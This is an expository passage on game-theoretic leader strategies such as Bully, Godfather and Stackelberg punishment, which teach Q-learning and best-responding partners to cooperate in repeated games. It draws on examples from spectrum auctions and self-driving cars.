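# Leader strategies that teach learning opponents to cooperate in repeated games

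## Repeated games, learning partners and the choice to lead or follow

In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision again and again, see what everyone did each time, and receive a payoff after every round. Two shops that set their prices each morning play such a game, and so do two programs that bid against each other in a daily auction. Because the players will meet again, each can try to do better either as a follower, by watching its partner and adapting, or as a leader (or teacher), by choosing actions for their effect on what the partner does later. The partner may be a person or a machine, and either a rival or an ally.

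Following is the standard approach in machine learning for games. It works very well against a partner that never changes, but it causes problems when the partner is a follower too.

### Three games

A payoff matrix describes a single round. One player picks a row while the other picks a column, and the cell where they cross gives each player's payoff. The experiments in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) use matrices with two actions per player, "cooperate" and "defect". Mutual cooperation always pays each player 3, and mutual defection always pays each player 1. Only the payoffs for mismatched actions vary, which is enough to produce very different games. Both players face the same payoffs, so the table lists only one player's.

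| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance | Chicken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Security level | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma the best response is always to defect, which earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. In assurance (also known as the stag hunt) it is to match the partner. In chicken, named after drivers who speed towards each other to see who swerves, it is to do the opposite of what the partner does, with swerving counted as cooperation.

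When both players' actions are best responses to each other, neither gains by changing alone, and the pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has one, mutual defection, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Assurance has a good equilibrium, where both cooperate, and a poor one, where both defect. Chicken has two lopsided ones, in which one player gets 3.5 and the other 1.5. (Assurance and chicken each have a further equilibrium in which both players toss a coin.)

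The last row of the table gives the security level, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the partner does. It is the better of the two actions' worst-case payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma and in assurance, cooperating can bring 0 while defecting never brings less than 1, so the level is 1. In chicken, defecting can bring 1 while cooperating never brings less than 1.5, so the level is 1.5. Randomising between the two actions doesn't raise the level, because against a partner who always defects the player would average between 0 and 1 in the first two games and between 1 and 1.5 in chicken. The security level is therefore also the harshest punishment a partner can impose, which limits what a leader can threaten.

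Repetition changes the best response because a strategy can make each move depend on the history of play. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, point out that in the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the only best response to a partner whose choices ignore the past. Against tit-for-tat, however, constant cooperation earns 3 per round, while constant defection earns about 1.

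### Three ways to follow

Littman and Stone used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, for their followers. The simplest version, Q0, keeps one number for each action, an estimate of the total payoff to which the action leads. In each round the learner picks the action with the higher estimate, except that with a small probability ε it picks at random, in case a neglected action has become the better one. It then collects its payoff r and updates the estimate for the action it just played:

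Q(action) ← (1 − α) · Q(action) + α · [r + γ · (highest Q)]

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future payoffs count. In the experiments α was 0.1, γ was 0.9 and ε was 0.1. Suppose a learner values cooperation at 30, the discounted value of receiving 3 every round forever. It cooperates, but its partner defects, so it receives 0. If 30 was the highest value in the table, the new estimate is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 30) = 29.7. One defection by the partner lowers the estimate by only 0.3, but a long run of them will push it below the estimate for defecting.

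Q1 works the same way but also records its own last action and keeps separate estimates for rounds after cooperation and rounds after defection. This is just enough memory to detect that a partner rewards cooperation and punishes defection, whereas Q0 cannot connect a punishment with the move that provoked it.

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object to plain Q-learning in games because its formula leaves out the partner. It treats the partner as a passive environment, even though the value of every action depends on what the partner chooses.

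Fictitious play, a much older rule, does model the partner, though crudely. As Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) describe it in *Multiagent Systems*, the player counts how often the partner has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities for the next round, plays a best response, and updates the counts after each round. If the partner has cooperated in three of five rounds, the player expects cooperation with probability 0.6. In the assurance game, that makes cooperation worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and defection worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so the player cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same history makes defection worth 3.4 and cooperation worth 1.8, so the player defects. The rule assumes that the partner's habits are fixed, which is false whenever the partner is also learning.

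One common yardstick for followers is regret. Hold the partner's actual moves fixed, work out what each single action would have earned if the player had used it in every round, and subtract what the player really earned from the best of those totals:

regret = max over a of Σₖ [R(a, bₖ) − R(aₖ, bₖ)]

Here aₖ and bₖ are the moves that the player and the partner made in round k, and R is the player's payoff. A learning rule has no regret if, against any partner, the average per round shrinks to zero or below in the long run. (A stricter variant, swap regret, considers replacing each of the player's actions separately.)

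Holding the partner's moves fixed can make regret misleading. A player who cooperates with tit-for-tat for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma earns 30. Defecting against those same ten cooperative moves would have earned 50, so the player's regret is 20. But a player who defected ten times would have earned only 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, because tit-for-tat would have defected in every round after the first. Powers and colleagues conclude that only constant defection satisfies the no-regret standard against tit-for-tat. They trace the problem to the theory's origins in large populations, where one player's behaviour has little effect on what others do next.

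### When two followers meet

Littman and Stone paired their Q-learners for 30,000 rounds, averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000, and repeated each pairing 100 times. The table gives the mean payoff, with the standard deviation across the 100 runs in brackets.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance | Chicken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q0 with Q0 | 1.18 (0.12) | 1.43 (0.76) | 2.45 (0.70) |
| Q1 with Q1 | 1.20 (0.09) | 1.66 (0.85) | 2.87 (0.02) |

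In the prisoner's dilemma, both kinds of follower ended up in mutual defection. Defection gives a higher payoff at every step, so its estimated value rises above that of cooperation, and once one learner defects, cooperation looks even worse to the other. The learners averaged barely more than the payoff of about 1.15 that two players would get if they always intended to defect and cooperated only through random exploration.

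In assurance, the learners failed in a different way. Each pair settled on one of the two equilibria, depending largely on chance in the early rounds. Allowing for exploration, a pair that settles on cooperation should average about 2.8 and a pair that settles on defection about 1.0. The mean and spread for Q0 are consistent with only about one pair in four settling on cooperation. That suggests a clear bias towards defection, although Littman and Stone describe the learners as having no particular bias between the two outcomes. Fictitious play can also get stuck on defection. Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain that its players never leave an equilibrium in which each would lose by switching alone, and mutual defection in assurance is such an equilibrium.

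In chicken, most pairs of followers ended up with one player defecting and the other giving way. Which player defected was random, so the average payoff was near 2.5. The Q1 pairs did better, which surprised Littman and Stone. Their preliminary explanation is that the learners cooperate for a while, try defection, earn less once the partner adapts, and go back to cooperating, repeating this cycle every few dozen rounds.

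Later research found similar cycles in the prisoner's dilemma, so two followers do not always end in defection. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied memoryless Q-learners in a version where each player has two dollars and may invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Each player always earns more by keeping the money. Yet in simulations the learners settled on mutual defection only when g was low. At higher values they cooperated most of the time, with interruptions.

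The learners return to cooperation through a kind of correlated mistake. While both cooperate, occasional exploration reveals that defection pays well, so one learner switches and the other soon follows. Once both defect, their estimates for defection drop fast because they play it constantly. They rarely try cooperation, so their estimates for it still reflect the higher payoffs they got when both cooperated, and both switch back. Using a continuous-time approximation with identical learners, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this can happen only if ε is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). The limit is about 0.67 at g = 1.8 and about 0.18 at g = 1.2. Even below the limit, whether it happens depends on the learners' starting estimates.

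Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive an equivalent threshold but are critical of the cooperation it permits, which they attribute to insufficient exploration. Among memoryless learners in their version of the dilemma, mutual defection is the only outcome where both learners play a best response.

Learners with memory can sustain cooperation by punishing defection. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) gave each learner a record of both players' last moves, which is more than Q1 has, and kept the learners exploring throughout. For some payoffs and settings, the learners spent most of their time in cooperative strategies. The important one is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after rounds in which the two players' moves matched and defects after rounds in which they differed.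 It punishes a lone defection and then returns to cooperating, so a random slip doesn't end cooperation permanently.

These results show that followers can reach cooperation by luck, or because their settings happen to suit the game. But a follower doesn't choose its actions to produce cooperation, and if two followers are stuck in defection, neither tries to change that.

### Leading without talking

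Bidders in real auctions try to influence each other's bids. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions licences to use radio frequencies in many regional markets at once. One sale that ended in January 2001 brought in over $16 billion. Bidders would profit from dividing the markets among themselves instead of driving up prices everywhere, but the law treats explicit talks about this as collusion. They can still make threats with their bids. If a rival competes for a licence they want, they can raise the price of one that the rival wants.

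Cramton and Schwartz (2002), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, examined one sale for "code bids", in which the last few digits of a bid gave the number of a related market. Bidders used these codes to tell rivals where to bid or which licences to avoid. Only a small fraction of bidders commonly used code bids and retaliation, but they won more than 40% of the spectrum for sale and paid significantly less for what they won. This is what one would expect if rivals were backing off, though it doesn't prove that the threats caused the discount, since these bidders may have differed from the rest in other ways.

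Littman and Stone use a toy auction that two bidders repeat every day. There are two items, each worth $4 to either bidder, and bids run from $1 to $3. If only one bidder goes after an item, it sells for $1 and that bidder makes $3. If both do, the price rises to $3 and the winner is chosen at random, so each expects to make $0.50. Suppose each bidder always bids on a different item and must decide whether to bid on the other one too. If both hold back, each makes $3 a day. If one bids on both items while the other holds back, the first makes $3.50 and the second $0.50. If both bid on both, each makes $1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and two simple followers could easily end up making $1 a day each.

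A bidder who leads can change the calculation by holding back only as long as its rival does. If the rival stops holding back, it gains an extra $0.50 that day but loses $2 a day for as long as both bidders then go after both items. This works only if the rival understands the threat, believes it, and can connect the later losses with its own earlier bid. A learner like Q0 can't make that connection.

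Leading can also leave a player worse off. Powers and colleagues give an example in which one of a player's two actions always earns less than the other. If the player avoids the inferior action, a learning partner settles on a reply that gives the player 2 per round. If the player keeps repeating it, the partner may learn a different reply that gives the player 3. Against a partner that doesn't learn, repeating the inferior action only lowers the player's payoff. The result can be even worse when both players try to lead. Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe a game in which both players earn 1 if they pick the same side and nothing otherwise. Either could teach the other which side to pick, but if both insist on teaching and start on different sides, they never earn anything.

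Littman and Stone proposed Bully, which commits to one action and waits for the partner to adapt, and Godfather, which offers cooperation and punishes refusal. They designed both for partners that follow, and concluded that it isn't clear whether a player should lead or follow when its partner is unknown. Researchers have since disagreed about when a player benefits from leading.

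## Leading by commitment: the Bully strategy

The simplest way to lead is to choose one action and stick to it. A follower adapts to its partner's actions, so if the leader never changes, the follower does all the adjusting. The leader can predict how the follower would respond to each action and commit to the one with the best result for itself.

Littman and Stone's Bully does this in two steps. For each of its own actions i, it uses the partner's payoffs M₂ to find the partner's best response j*(i). It then uses its own payoffs M₁ to pick the action that earns it the most after that response:

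j*(i) = the action j with the highest M₂(i, j)

i* = the action i with the highest M₁(i, j*(i))

If the partner has several equally good responses, Littman and Stone recommend assuming it will choose the one worst for the leader. Economists call a player who commits in this way a Stackelberg leader. The standard example is a firm that sets its output before its competitor does. The Stackelberg value is the most such a leader can earn.

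| | If Bully cooperates | If Bully defects | Bully's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner defects, Bully gets 0 | Partner defects, Bully gets 1 | Defect |
| Assurance | Partner cooperates, Bully gets 3 | Partner defects, Bully gets 1 | Cooperate |
| Chicken | Partner defects, Bully gets 1.5 | Partner cooperates, Bully gets 3.5 | Defect |

The name Bully suits only chicken, where the strategy does well at its partner's expense. In assurance, the same rule leads both players to the outcome they like best.

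### What Bully earns against learners

Littman and Stone tested Bully against Q0 and Q1 the same way they had tested pairs of followers. Against either learner, Bully averaged about 3.37 in chicken, 2.85 in assurance and 1.20 in the prisoner's dilemma. Pairs of Q0 learners had averaged 2.45, 1.43 and 1.18.

Simple arithmetic reproduces Bully's scores. The learners explored in 10% of rounds, but half of those random picks matched the action they would have played anyway. They therefore strayed from their best response in only 5% of rounds:

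- Chicken: 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375
- Assurance: 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85
- Prisoner's dilemma: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.20

The match suggests that the learners had fully adapted by the time scoring began. They did so in nearly every run, since Bully's scores varied by only about 0.01 between runs. In the assurance game, pairs of learners often got stuck in mutual defection, but with Bully as the leader the outcome no longer depended on chance.

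By the same arithmetic, the learner earns 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.95 in assurance, about twice what it averaged with another Q0. In chicken it earns 0.95 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.475, about 1 less than with another Q0.

Bully can lead even a learner with no memory of past moves. Bully never changes its strategy, and Q-learning reliably finds the best response to a fixed strategy. The learner only needs to learn which action has the higher payoff. It doesn't need to recognize a threat or connect a punishment with something it did earlier.

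These scores leave out the early rounds, when the leader loses by refusing to give way. Suppose a Q0 learner in chicken is used to partners who give way. It values defection at 35 (3.5 every round forever) and cooperation at 15 (1.5 every round forever). Against Bully, each mutual defection gives the learner 1 and moves its estimate for defection 1% of the way towards 10. Ignoring exploration, the estimate takes about 160 rounds to fall below 15. Bully earns 1 in each of those rounds, 0.5 less than it would by giving way, so it loses about 80. Once the learner starts cooperating, Bully earns 2 more per round than it would by giving way, so it recovers the loss in 40 rounds. A game of 100 rounds would end before the learner started cooperating, so Bully would recover none of its loss.

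### Committing to a mixture

A leader can sometimes earn more by committing to a mixture of actions, with fixed probabilities, than by committing to one. The example of the player who gains by repeating an inferior action shows how. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, give its payoffs, with the leader's first in each cell:

| | Partner plays Left | Partner plays Right |
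| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader plays Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Leader plays Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Bully plays the inferior action, Up, because the partner's best response to it is Right, which pays the leader 3.

The leader wants to play Down as often as possible while the partner plays Right. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) describes a general way to find the best mixture. For each of the partner's actions, the leader finds its best mixture among those to which that action is a best response, then chooses the best of these mixtures. If the leader plays Up with probability p, Left earns the partner 1 − p and Right earns it 2p, so Right is a best response when p is at least 1/3.

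- If the partner plays Left, the leader earns p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. The best it can do is p = 0, which pays 2.
- If the partner plays Right, the leader earns 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p. The best it can do is p = 1/3, which pays 11/3, or about 3.67.

The best mixture therefore gives the leader 0.67 more than the best single action, Up, but it lowers the partner's payoff from 2 to 2/3. That 2/3 is the partner's security level, and it is less than the 1 the partner would get if the leader never tried to lead and simply played Down.

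Committing to a mixture is different from choosing a commitment at random. Conitzer explains that if the partner sees the leader's action before moving, it will respond to that action, and the leader can get no more than 3. The mixture works only if the partner knows the probabilities but not the leader's next move. In a repeated game with simultaneous moves, a partner can learn the probabilities from past rounds.

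The best mixture is also fragile. At p = 1/3 the partner is indifferent between Left and Right, and if it happens to choose Left, the leader's payoff drops from 11/3 to 5/3. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that this problem is almost universal. In nearly all games, the leader's best commitment is either a single action with only one best response, or a mixture to which the partner has another, equally good response that would hurt the leader. (The exceptions are so rare that payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of producing one.)

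The leader can avoid the tie by playing Up slightly more often, but a small margin may not be enough against a partner that is still learning. Suppose the partner estimates the leader's probabilities from the last 20 rounds. If the leader plays Up with probability p = 0.35, it would average 3.65 against a partner that knew p. But in about 42% of rounds, the last 20 moves include six Ups or fewer, so the partner plays Left. The leader's average drops to about 2.8, which is worse than always playing Up. With p = 0.5, the partner makes this mistake in only about 6% of rounds, and the leader averages about 3.4.

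Mixing does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, assurance or chicken. In all three, the best commitment is the single action that Bully plays.

### Making a commitment believable

Keeping a commitment to Up is harder for a person or a firm than for a program that can only play Up, because they could get a higher payoff in every round by playing Down. Conitzer points out that announcing the inferior action achieves nothing on its own, since the partner expects the leader to go back on its word. A partner that reasons about the leader's incentives may need more convincing than one that only extrapolates from the leader's behaviour.

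A reputation can make a leader's commitment credible. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) studied one long-lived player who faces a series of partners, each of whom plays only once but sees everything that happened before. A chain store that faces a new competitor in one town after another is in roughly this position. The partners think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player is the kind who always plays the single action it would do best to commit to. Levine and Fudenberg proved that, in any Nash equilibrium, a sufficiently patient player earns close to its Stackelberg value from single actions, or more.

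Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, gives a short proof, illustrated here with the game above. Suppose the partners begin with a 1% suspicion that the leader always plays Up. A partner plays Left only if it thinks the probability of Up is 1/3 or less. If the leader then plays Up, the partners update their suspicion by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence), which means dividing it by that probability, so it at least triples. The suspicion can triple only four times, from 1% to 81%, because a fifth tripling would take it past 100%, so a leader that always plays Up will face Left at most four times. Even if the suspicion starts at one in a million, the limit is 12.

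A few bad rounds matter little to a patient player, so it earns almost 3 per round by always playing Up. Any strategy it uses in equilibrium must earn it at least as much. The theorem requires only that the player could play Up forever, not that it does.

The argument relies on each partner caring only about the current round. A long-lived partner must also consider how the leader will react if the partner gives in. Wolitzky explains that a leader can repeat an action to convince its partner that it will keep doing so while the partner holds out, but this repetition can't show what the leader will do once the partner gives in. The partner may suspect that the leader will then punish it. If both players are equally patient, the leader may not be willing to repeat the action long enough to overcome that suspicion.

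*Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games* (Thomas and Cripps, 1997) proves that this can undo the benefit of a reputation almost completely. If the players are equally patient and the chance of real commitment is small, the leader can end up close to its security level, even when both players want the same outcome. In Wolitzky's example, both players get 1 if both choose B and nothing otherwise. Each might be committed to B, yet in some equilibria both average close to 0. The theory no longer rules out such an outcome, though that doesn't mean it is likely.

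*Reputation in Repeated Moral Hazard Games* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2014) later restored the guarantee in some cases, and showed that noise can help a leader even when its partner is equally patient. In the paper's model, the leader sees only an unreliable signal of what the partner did. Mistaken signals occasionally trigger each of the leader's rewards and punishments, so the partner gets to see them all. The result holds for certain classes of games, and only if the partner thinks the leader might be committed to a suitable strategy.

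In another case, described by Wolitzky, the leader is much more patient than its partner, and the leader's chosen action already holds the partner to its security level. The partner then can't be punished with anything worse for giving way. Chicken fits this description, because a partner who gives way to Bully gets 1.5, which is its security level. Assurance does not, because a partner who follows Bully's lead gets 3 and could be punished down to 1. Against a sophisticated partner, bullying may therefore be easier to establish than a generous lead. Simple learners such as Q0 don't anticipate such punishment, so the problem doesn't arise with them.

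### Leading a teammate

Leading can also help when the players' interests don't conflict. Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, consider two agents that share every payoff but can't communicate. For example, a new trading program might have to work with an old one that a firm depends on and can't easily change. The old program plays a best response to its partner's recent moves, and the new one knows this and plans accordingly.

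In their main example each agent has three actions, and the table gives the payoff to the team.

| | Teammate plays 0 | Teammate plays 1 | Teammate plays 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader plays 0 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader plays 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Leader plays 2 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The agents start in the top left cell, where the payoff is 25 per round. If the teammate best-responds to the leader's previous action, the agents will stay there unless the leader accepts a temporary loss. The best cell has a payoff of 40, and the leader has two sensible routes to it.

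The leader can jump straight to action 2. The teammate is still responding to action 0, so the team gets 0 in that round and 40 from then on. Stone and colleagues compare routes by their total shortfall from 40 per round, including the starting round, so the jump has a shortfall of 15 + 40 = 55. Alternatively, the leader can play action 1 first, which gives the team 10. The teammate then switches to action 1 while the leader moves on to action 2, so the team gets 33 in that round and 40 after that. This longer route has a smaller shortfall of 15 + 30 + 7 = 52.

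If the teammate instead responds to the average of the leader's last three moves, it changes course more slowly, and the ranking reverses. The leader must then play action 2 twice before the teammate follows, and the jump costs 15 + 40 + 40 = 95. On the gradual route, the leader has to spend two rounds at 10 and three at 33, which costs 15 + 60 + 21 = 96. (Stone and colleagues give 106, because they enter the first loss as 25 instead of 15, but the jump is cheaper either way.)

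With a teammate that remembers one move, the route that loses the least payoff never takes more rounds than the number of actions available to the agent with fewer, and a computer can find it quickly. A longer memory makes the search much harder. On a laptop, Stone and colleagues' program could solve games with 60 actions per agent in under 30 seconds when the teammate remembered one move, but only games with four actions per agent when it remembered five moves.

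They also generated random games to see how often a gradual route is worthwhile. With three actions per player and a one-move memory, only 44 of 1,000 games had a starting point from which the leader should not go directly to its final action. With ten actions per player, 928 did. A leader with many actions will therefore often do better by guiding its partner in stages than by committing to its final action at once, as Bully does.

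Random behaviour by the teammate can change which outcome the leader should aim for, as well as how to get there. In another of their examples, the leader should aim for the best outcome, worth 100, when the teammate acts at random up to 30% of the time. At 40%, it should aim for an outcome worth 99 instead, because the teammate's random moves lower the payoff less there.

This depends on the leader predicting the teammate correctly. If the teammate in the main example always plays 0, the leader's best choice is also to play 0, which gives the team 25 in every round. If the leader instead plays 2 and waits for the teammate to follow, the team gets 0 in every round.

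### Where commitment fails

Bully has the same weakness. In assurance, it cooperates forever with a partner that always defects, and earns 0 per round when it could guarantee itself 1. In chicken, it earns 1 against such a partner instead of 1.5. These payoffs are the same whether the partner is a simple program that can't learn, a stubborn person or another Bully.

In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Powers and Shoham tested a version of Bully that can commit to mixed strategies. Across a large collection of games, it did well against learning algorithms but poorly against partners with fixed strategies. The learning algorithms did well against those partners.

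Bully can also fail against a partner that does learn, if Bully has the wrong payoffs for that partner. Suppose Bully uses the payoffs for chicken, but its partner actually gets 2 from mutual defection instead of 1. The partner then learns to defect too, because it would get only 1.5 by giving way. Bully keeps defecting and gets 1 per round, although it could have got 1.5 by cooperating.

This gives partners a reason to seem stubborn. Littman and Stone note that in chicken it helps to "act stupid", since a player who can convince its partner that it will always defect eventually gets its way. They add that a player may benefit from convincing a leader that the player can't recognise the effects of its own actions, because threats would then be pointless.

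In the prisoner's dilemma, committing to an action doesn't help the leader, even when the partner learns perfectly and the leader knows the partner's payoffs. The partner's best response to any fixed action or mixture is to defect, so the leader can't earn more than 1, apart from what it gains when the partner cooperates anyway. Bully earned 1.20, no more than two Q1 learners earned without a leader. To make cooperation worthwhile for the partner, the leader has to base its moves on what the partner does.

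## Leading by offer and punishment: the Godfather strategy

The simplest way to lead by offer and punishment is to cooperate only when the partner has just cooperated. If the partner then loses more in later rounds by defecting than it gains at once, cooperating is its best response, even if it is selfish.

### An offer backed by a threat

Littman and Stone designed Godfather to apply this idea in any repeated game for two players:

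1. Find a targetable pair, meaning one action for each player that together give both more than their security levels.
2. Make the offer by playing one half of the pair in the first round, and again after every round in which the partner played the other half.
3. After any other round, carry out the threat by playing whatever holds the partner to its security level.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only targetable pair is mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3 instead of 1. Defection holds the partner to 1. Godfather therefore cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, which is tit-for-tat. It plays the same way in assurance and chicken, but in chicken it earns less by punishing a defector than it would by giving way.

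Whether the offer is worth accepting depends on how much the partner values future payoffs. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a partner facing tit-for-tat has a very small problem to solve, because it only needs to know tit-for-tat's next move, which copies the partner's last one. The table gives the total discounted payoff of three plans for different values of the discount factor γ.

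| Partner's plan | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 7.50 | 15.00 | 30.00 |
| Always defect | 6.50 | 9.00 | 14.00 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 7.81 | 13.89 | 26.32 |

An impatient partner does best by alternating between defecting for 5 and cooperating for 0 while tit-for-tat retaliates. Steady cooperation is best only if γ is at least 2/3. If the leader instead defects forever after a single defection, a γ of 1/2 is enough, but one mistake ends cooperation permanently.

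### Which learners Godfather can teach

Littman and Stone's learners had a γ of 0.9, so they were patient enough for the offer to work. Tested in the same way as Bully, Godfather earned these average payoffs (standard deviations in brackets):

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance | Chicken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Godfather with Q0 | 1.38 (0.32) | 1.39 (0.68) | 2.85 (0.01) |
| Godfather with Q1 | 2.95 (0.00) | 2.81 (0.01) | 2.95 (0.00) |

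With Q1, Godfather reached mutual cooperation in all three games, and no other pairing did so in the prisoner's dilemma. The average payoff falls slightly short of 3 because Q1 explores, straying from cooperation in 5% of rounds, and Godfather copies each stray move one round later. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected average is therefore 0.9025 × 3 + 0.0475 × 5 + 0.0475 × 0 + 0.0025 × 1, or 2.95.

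The learner earns the same 2.95. In chicken, this is twice the 1.475 it earns against Bully, while the leader earns only about 0.43 less than it would by bullying.

Q0 fails to learn because it attributes Godfather's punishments and rewards to the wrong actions. Suppose it is cooperating with Godfather and tries defecting once. It gets a payoff of 5, which raises its estimate for defection. The punishment comes a round later, when Q0 has usually gone back to cooperating, so the payoff of 0 lowers its estimate for cooperation. If Q0 is defecting and tries cooperating once, it gets 0 for cooperating. Godfather's reward comes a round later, when Q0 is usually defecting again, so it raises the estimate for defection.

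Q1's estimates for the rounds after its own defections are low. Q-learning includes the value of the next round in its estimate for the current action, so these low values also reduce Q1's estimate for defecting. Q1 remembers only its own last action, which is the only memory that Garrido-Merchán's small problem requires.

Chicken is an exception because Q0 can respond to the punishment there without memory. When Godfather defects, the learner immediately gets 1.5 for cooperating instead of 1 for defecting. Q0 keeps returning to defection, much as pairs of Q1 learners do in chicken, but cooperates long enough in between to bring the average to 2.85.

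### Godfather++ and the trouble with long punishments

In some games, no single pair of actions is a fair target. Suppose two friends enjoy dinner only if they choose the same restaurant. At one restaurant the first friend gets 2 and the second gets 1, and at the other the payoffs are reversed. Taking turns gives each of them 1.5 on average. The method in Littman and Stone (2005), *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, can find such arrangements and support them with threats. Crandall and Goodrich (2005), in *Learning to Teach and Follow in Repeated Games*, call the resulting strategy Godfather++.

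Godfather++ subtracts each player's security level from its average payoff and picks the outcome with the largest product of these differences. In the restaurant game, the security level is 2/3, which a player can guarantee by choosing its favourite a third of the time. Taking turns scores 5/6 × 5/6 = 0.69, while always going to the same restaurant scores 4/3 × 1/3 = 0.44, so Godfather++ chooses taking turns. If the partner departs from the plan, Godfather++ punishes it for a fixed number of rounds, calculated from the payoffs.

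The method builds on the folk theorem, which states that in endlessly repeated games, threats of punishment can sustain in equilibrium any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than their security levels. For two players, a computer can find such an equilibrium quickly. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024) notes that the problem becomes hard with three or more players, though programs can often solve it fast in practice. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, show that it is manageable even then if the players are computers with limited time and standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

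Crandall and Goodrich's objections are about partners that have to learn. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a fixed punishment may need to last more than one round. A defection raises the partner's payoff by 2, and each round of punishment lowers its payoff by 2 if it defends itself by defecting, so one round only cancels the gain. When punishment lasts two or more rounds, a learner that remembers only the previous round can't tell how long it has been punished or which of its moves caused the punishment. Crandall and Goodrich saw this problem when they tested their own teaching algorithm in a game that often needed two rounds of punishment. Their learners missed some of the punishments, and payoffs were lower than they would have been with longer memories.

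Punishment can also reduce Godfather++'s own payoff more than necessary, because the strategy does not take that payoff into account while punishing. The partner is not guaranteed to learn to cooperate, and in chicken, the punisher loses 0.5 in every round against a partner that never learns. Godfather++ also requires knowledge of the full payoff matrix and of every move the partner makes.

### Punishing at the lowest cost

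A leader can reduce the expense by punishing only as hard as it needs to. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, define a Stackelberg punishment as the strategy that pays the leader the most while holding a best-responding partner to a chosen limit θ:

maximise V₁(π, b(π)) subject to V₂(π, b(π)) ≤ θ

Here π is the leader's strategy, b(π) is the partner's best response to it, and V₁ and V₂ are the payoffs of the leader and the partner. Without the limit, this is the ordinary Stackelberg problem that a bullying leader solves. Setting θ at the partner's security level gives the harshest possible punishment, in the form that lowers the leader's own payoff least.

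One example concerns self-driving cars, whose caution invites human drivers to push in. In an online game, a participant and a simulated self-driving car met at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and the nearer car had the right of way. In each of 20 rounds, participants earned 13 cents minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross. For a control group, the self-driving car always followed the right-of-way rules and backed off if the human drove onto the bridge out of turn. For the other group, it did the same, but if the human drove on out of turn, it spent the next round punishing them.

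With no limit on the participant's payoff, the car's most profitable strategy was to be a bully itself and always cross first. The harshest punishment was to block the bridge forever. Cooper and colleagues set the limit at two cents, which led the car to block the bridge for 18 seconds and then drive on.

About 15% of participants in each group never bullied the car. Of those who did, all 16 in the control group bullied it again, compared with 17 of 31 in the group that faced punishment. A difference that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0016). One participant wrote that a single punishment was enough to show that bullying wasn't worthwhile.

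The experiment shows that punishment deters many drivers, but not that the milder kind works as well as a harsher one, since no group faced a harsher one. The punishing car also sounded its horn when a driver bullied it and throughout each punishment. Cooper and colleagues found informally that people didn't understand the car's behavior without the horn, so some of the effect may come from the horn. Their method is also efficient only if the players take turns and the game branches like a tree, and even this simple bridge, with four positions for each car, needed a tree of 2.6 million nodes.

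### Extortion

Tit-for-tat gives its partner an equal share of the benefits of cooperation, but a selfish leader might offer less. Littman and Stone suspected that a leader could score higher against Q0 than tit-for-tat does by repeatedly teaching Q0 to cooperate and then exploiting it for a few rounds, though this would require detailed knowledge of Q0's settings. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that take a larger share without this knowledge.

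These strategies remember only the previous round and set a probability of cooperating after each of its four possible outcomes. With the right probabilities, the leader can force a fixed relation between the two long-run average payoffs, s₁ for the leader and s₂ for the partner:

s₁ − 1 = χ · (s₂ − 1)

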